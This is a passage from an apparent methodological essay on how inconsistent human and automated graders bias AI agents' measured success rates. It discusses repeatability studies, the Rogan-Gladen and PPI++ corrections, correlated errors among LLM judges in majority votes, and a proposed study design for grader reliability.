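A reference made from such verdicts can be wrong. Kim and colleagues, who all work for the company that built the agent, had two physicians review 17 cases in which the agent had rated a reading at least two levels more urgent than the majority did. After discussion, the physicians decided the agent hadn't overreacted in any of them. The majority verdict may well have understated the urgency. However, checking only the cases where the agent and clinicians disagree can raise the agent's score but never lower it, because nobody looks for cases in which they made the same mistake.

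Granqvist and colleagues also tested the repeatability of automated judges by running each of four models three times on the same 30 answers. Fleiss's kappa between runs was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. These values are mostly higher than the 0.69 for the experts' agreement with themselves, although the two kinds of kappa aren't strictly comparable.

Greater consistency did not remove bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the experts' majority on the completeness of seven answers and was stricter every time. It also differed on the clarity of four answers, where it was always more generous.

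### Error or a different standard

When two graders disagree, at least one may have made a mistake, and they may also want different things from the work. One manager might reject a report because a table is missing, while another accepts it because the conclusion is right. Treating this difference in priorities as noise would average the two managers' opinions into a standard that neither holds.

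In four of the ChatInvent study's seven disputes over completeness, the automated judge took marks off because the agent's table lacked a column that the instructions required. In two of those four, the expert also noticed the missing column but still called the answer complete. The judge applied the written instructions, whereas the experts seem to have asked whether a chemist could use the answer. Both standards are reasonable, and AstraZeneca would have to decide which it wants to measure.

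The experts also disagreed with each other about whether the agent had done less than its role required. One said it had in 1 of 30 answers, and another said it had in 13. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this to different interpretations of the scoring guide. A difference that large is unlikely to come from random lapses, and a more precise guide would probably reduce it.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three experts who rated AI responses about mental health agreed poorly on every aspect and disagreed most on the items where the stakes were highest. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical principles, and interviews with the experts support this.

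The negative coefficient is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. If one expert always gives high scores and the others always give low ones, alpha is negative even if none of them has read the responses. The experts' explanations are more persuasive because they describe different ideas of what an AI system should do for someone in distress.

As with inspectors, comparing graders' agreement with themselves and with each other can help to decide between the two explanations. GDPval's figures show how much the answer could matter. The table below assumes there are no ties and uses the formula from the drug-vial studies to work out what the experts' 70.8% agreement would mean for different levels of repeatability:

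| Experts repeat their own verdict | Typical difference between two experts' chances of preferring the AI's work | Disagreement left if all experts applied the same standard |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | Almost none | Almost all |
| 80% | 30 percentage points | 68% |
| 90% | 44 percentage points | 34% |
| 95% | 49 percentage points | 17% |

In the first row, OpenAI could get a more reliable score by having more experts grade each piece of work. In the last row, more experts would give a steadier average, but the average would depend on which experts OpenAI recruited. It would be more informative to find out what the experts disagree about and report the results separately for each standard. GDPval's published figures are consistent with either row.

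When two graders consistently disagree, one of them may be wrong. An inspector at the Sibiu lighting plant kept passing the same bad lights. Graders can also repeat a mistake because they have misread the task or don't know a relevant fact. One way to check is to show both graders the point that one of them may have missed and ask them to judge again. If a grader's verdict changes, that grader had probably overlooked something. If both accept the facts and still disagree, as in the case of the missing column, they are more likely to be applying different standards.

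As with borderline vials, inconsistent verdicts don't always mean the grader was careless. A maintainer who wavers over a patch that is almost good enough needs a clearer rule or a middle category more than a warning.

Consistent differences between graders can also distort a score over time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter one joined and began scoring about half of each batch. Their scores on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

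The new reviewer's arrival alone would have lowered the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations, half of 0.79. Zhang and Esposito estimated how strict each reviewer was from the batches both had scored, then removed the difference. After this correction and some smoothing, the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. The uncorrected scores had levelled off, so the company could have wrongly concluded that its agent had stopped improving, even if neither reviewer had made a mistake.

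The correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays the same. If the first reviewer had gradually become more lenient, part of the apparent improvement would have come from that change. The company could check this by mixing some of the March recordings into her August batch and comparing her new scores for them with her old ones. The recordings haven't changed, so any consistent shift in the scores must come from the reviewer.

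Memory is a greater problem for this kind of work than for screws or vials, because someone who has spent an hour or two on a legal memo may recognise it months later. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar people find pairs of AI responses, showed annotators some pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. Annotators were highly consistent with themselves but agreed only moderately with each other. People can still recognise the text when the order is reversed, but they can't repeat a verdict just by remembering which side they chose.

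Cost is probably the main reason repeats are rare. GDPval reports that an expert takes an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of AI work, at a cost of about $86. Fifty repeat judgments would take about 91 hours and cost about $4,300. If experts truly agreed with themselves 85% of the time, fifty repeats would estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell the first row of the table from the last.

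## How inconsistent labels change an agent's measured success rate

An agent's measured success rate is the share of its work that graders pass. Graders pass some bad work and reject some good work, and testing the agent on more tasks doesn't remove the resulting bias. If θ is the true success rate, a is the graders' miss rate and b is their false-alarm rate, the measured rate p is on average

p = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

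The first term is the good work that graders pass, and the second is the bad work that they pass. Suppose graders pass 90% of good work and reject 85% of bad work, so that b is 0.10 and a is 0.15:

| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 30% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

An agent that improves from 60% to 70% seems to improve by only 7.5 points. The measured gap between any two agents is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b (Youden's J), which is 0.75 here. The variation from the choice of tasks hardly shrinks, so a developer needs about 1.8 times as many tasks to detect the improvement as with perfect graders.

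The measured success rate of 60% is correct only because the graders' errors cancel, with wrongly rejected good work lowering it by 6 points and wrongly passed bad work raising it by 6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the errors cancel when the true success rate is a/(a + b), where a is the share of bad work that graders pass and b is the share of good work they reject. The measured rate is too high for agents below that point and too low for agents above it.

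The formula gives the same result whether graders label inconsistently or make the same mistake every time. As with the maintainers who reviewed merged patches, the only way to distinguish the two is to have graders judge the same work more than once.

### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − b).

A measured rate of 67.5% becomes (0.675 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 70%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It removes the bias but widens the margin of error, because it divides the sampling error by 0.75 as well. The two error rates are also estimates. If they come from m<sub>bad</sub> bad outputs and m<sub>good</sub> good ones, and graders judge n new outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

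[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m<sub>bad</sub> + θ²b(1 − b)/m<sub>good</sub>] / (1 − a − b)².

Suppose graders judge 500 outputs, and experts separately determine that 140 of another 200 are good and 60 are bad. The measured success rate of 67.5% has a 95% margin of error of 4.1 points. The corrected rate of 70% has a margin of 8.0 points, which would fall only to 5.9 points if the graders judged an unlimited number of outputs.

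If the 200 checked outputs are a random sample of the same agent's work, the developer could ignore the graders and report that 70% of the outputs are good. The margin would be 6.4 points, which is narrower than the corrected figure's. A third method, PPI++, starts from the success rate in the checked sample and adjusts it using the difference between the graders' pass rates on the 500 outputs and on the 200. Its margin would be about 5.0 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that PPI++ was also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for pass/fail labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

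An advantage of the older correction is that the checked outputs can come from outside the agent's own work and include far more failures, provided the graders' error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction this way. An automated judge labelled 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On pairs with known answers, it correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. When it labels 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure is only about 2%. Its three false positives in 94 are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1% to 9%, so all of that 5% could be mistakes. The study's confidence intervals include this uncertainty, and the paper states that the correction assumes constant error rates.

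That assumption is risky when comparing agents. Suppose the old and new agents both have a true success rate of 60%, but the new agent's failures look more convincing, so graders reject only 75% of them. The new agent's measured rate is then 64%, compared with 60% for the old agent. Correcting both rates with the graders' old error rates widens this false gap from 4 points to 5.3.

Fiedler found a much worse case with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered biology questions from an exam benchmark. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. Two automated judges graded the answers:

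| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw gap was in the wrong direction, and the shared correction in effect divided it by 0.38, making it almost three times as large. The resulting confidence interval, −49 to −19, wrongly excluded a tie. Using separate error rates avoided this mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

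Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. A comparison that passes this check can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was within the margin of error and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

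### Why beating human agreement proves little

Developers often check an automated judge by comparing how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If two graders have the error rates above and make errors independently, they agree on 82% of good work (0.9² + 0.1²) and 74.5% of bad work (0.85² + 0.15²). At a true success rate of 60%, they agree on 79% of all work. A judge that is always right agrees with one grader whenever that grader is right, which is 88% of the time (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.85).

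The judge can therefore agree with a grader at most 88% of the time, and a developer who sees that figure may blame the judge for the graders' mistakes. A judge that agrees with a grader 79% of the time does so only as often as another grader would. If its errors are independent of the graders' errors, it is about as accurate as they are, and a higher agreement rate means it is more accurate.

But the errors may not be independent. Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs are easy, and each grader is right about each of them 95% of the time. The other 20 are bad but look finished, and each grader passes them 80% of the time:

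| | Agreement with a grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another grader | 86% | 80% |
| A judge that is right on the easy outputs and passes all 20 bad ones | 92% | 80% |
| A judge that is always right | 80% | 100% |

The judge that passes all 20 bad outputs agrees with the graders more often than they agree with each other, because it always gives their most common verdict and they occasionally don't. The perfect judge agrees with them less often than they agree with each other, because it rejects bad outputs that they usually pass. A judge trained on the graders' labels could easily learn the same mistake. Comparing the judge with a separately established reference would expose the problem, and reviewing outputs that everyone passed might too.

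*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The reference decision was usually the majority verdict of three AI systems. Two clinicians reviewed each of 25 cases and agreed with each other on 80% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. The reference agreed with the clinicians more closely than they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.81.

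The clinicians read the three systems' reports but did not search the patient records themselves, so they would probably have missed any laboratory result that all three systems missed. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the review was not truly independent. In a separate sample, a clinician confirmed the reference in all 46 cases where the systems were unanimous and in 18 of 24 where they split two to one. A split verdict is therefore a good sign that a person should review the case. The 46 confirmations are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear to be.

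### When a majority vote helps

If three graders are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). With the error rates used earlier, the majority would pass 97% of good work and reject 94% of bad work. The measured gap between the two agents would be 9.1 points, close to the true gap of 10.

The gain depends on how the errors are spread across the outputs:

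| Each grader's chance of being right | One grader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on every output | 85% | 94% |
| 100% on seven outputs in ten, 50% on the rest | 85% | 85% |
| 100% on eight outputs in ten, 25% on the rest | 85% | 83% |

In the second row, the vote on a hard output still has only a 50% chance of being right. In the third row, most graders misjudge the hard outputs, so a vote makes the wrong verdict more likely.

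Results for automated judges are closer to the lower rows. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses for 400 pairs with known answers. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

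Choosing judges from different companies did not reduce the correlation between their errors, which was 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the first dataset this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models from different companies, because the weaker models made more errors, even though those errors were more independent.

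*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same pattern with nine mostly older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the reference. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while its best member scored 71.8% and a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, including a latent class model, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that prediction. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the items deliberately included many on which people disagree. Kohli estimates that ten human labels carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, assuming the people are interchangeable.

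Correlated votes also make differences between agents look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared two tests on samples of 100 pairs judged by ten models. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and the other treated each pair as one observation. In up to 28% of the samples, only the first test found a significant difference. The same caution applies to human graders, since if three people judge 100 outputs, their 300 labels still cover only 100 outputs.

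### Automated judges that repeat their errors

A program that always gives the same output for the same input has perfect repeatability, even when that output is wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the responses, and the other did so on 92.3%. Both models' scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine people's ratings and were too high on average. The more repeatable model was less accurate, with a correlation of 0.28 and scores 23 points too high, compared with 0.34 and 10 points for the other.

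Other automated judges are less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times each on 29 pairs of closely matched responses. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because most of the disagreement came from a minority of pairs, as with borderline parts and smudged fingerprints. The order of the two responses varied between runs, so some changes may reflect a bias toward whichever response came first. In *Rating Roulette*, the most consistent of three judges gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on one conversation benchmark.

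Yagubyan calculated that, on average, 11 runs were needed for a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50 runs. Running a judge 11 times costs little, but it only gives a better estimate of the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Chatrath and colleagues measured this directly in the agents they tested. Five agents answered the same 148 audit questions three times, choosing yes, no or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts. The researchers counted the cases in which all three verdicts matched and then separated correct matches from wrong ones:

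| Agent's model | All three verdicts match | Match and correct | Match and wrong | Wrong share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 63.5% | 13.5% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.4% | 59.5% | 18.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4% | 60.8% | 15.5% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more repeatable than GPT-5.5 but was more often consistently wrong. Depending on the agent, 48% to 64% of wrong verdicts came from cases that the agent got wrong in the same way every time, so asking again would not have raised any doubt about them.

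The split depends on the reference decisions, however. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest consistent errors, which may be partly because the reference decisions were based on their votes. If all three made the same mistake, it would appear in the table as a correct match. An unusually high share of the cases were also indeterminate, so these rates don't describe ordinary audits.

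The benchmark also used GPT-5.5 as an automated judge to check whether reports covered the required findings. When it graded 200 reports twice, 97.9% of its 1,331 decisions matched. Chatrath and colleagues note that regrading tests the judge's stability but not its bias, and they leave a comparison with an independent judge to future work.

### A study for people who grade agent transcripts

A team that relies on human labels can test its graders with a fairly small study. In one reasonable design, three graders each judge 50 transcripts (records of what an agent did and produced) twice, giving 300 verdicts. The team picks 30 of the transcripts at random from the agent's recent work. The other 20 are borderline cases, such as ones that earlier graders disagreed on or ones where the agent completed the main task but ignored a minor instruction. The team reports the results for the two groups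 separately.

The reference decisions come from experts who can run the agent's code and open its files. If the experts can't agree on a transcript, the team leaves it out of the error rates but can still use it to measure repeatability. The team removes the agent's name from the transcripts. Several weeks later, it mixes the repeats with new transcripts, and at the end it asks graders whether they recognised anything.

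GDPval reported an average of 109 minutes per assessment. At that rate, 300 verdicts would take 545 hours and cost about $26,000. If each transcript took ten minutes, they would take 50 hours.

Fifty transcripts allow only rough conclusions about one grader. If a grader repeats 45 of 50 verdicts, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 78% to 97%. If those 45 include 28 of the 30 random transcripts and 17 of the 20 borderline ones, the intervals are 78% to 99% and 62% to 97%, so the study can't show that the borderline transcripts were harder for this grader. Pooling the three graders helps only somewhat, because they all judged the same 50 transcripts.

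The study is also too small to correct a success rate. If 20 transcripts are bad and a grader passes them on 6 of 40 looks, the miss rate is 15%, with an interval of at least 6% to 30%. That uncertainty alone would put the corrected version of a measured 67.5% anywhere from 63% to 73%. The study is more useful for finding out what kind of problem the team has:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
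|---|---|---|
| Graders agree with themselves, each other and the reference | The standard is clear and the graders follow it | Use the labels, and repeat the study when the agent or the tasks change |
| Graders agree with themselves and each other, but not with the reference | A shared blind spot, or a wrong reference decision | Re-examine those transcripts with new evidence; adding similar graders won't help |
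| Graders agree with themselves but not with each other | Different standards | Decide which standard applies, rewrite the guide and retest on new transcripts |
| Graders waver only on borderline transcripts | The work is close to the limit | Add a middle category or a clearer rule, or take several verdicts on such work |
| Graders waver on ordinary transcripts too | Fatigue, too little time or confusing instructions | Shorten the sessions, simplify the task and train the graders |
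| One grader differs from the rest | A misreading, or something the others missed | Check that grader's reasons before retraining anyone |

The team can test an automated judge the same way at little extra cost. It should run the judge several times on the same 50 transcripts and count its consistent errors against the reference, as Chatrath and colleagues did. It should also check whether the judge and the graders get the same transcripts wrong. If they do, the judge's agreement with the graders will make it look more accurate than it is, and adding its vote to theirs will correct few of their errors.
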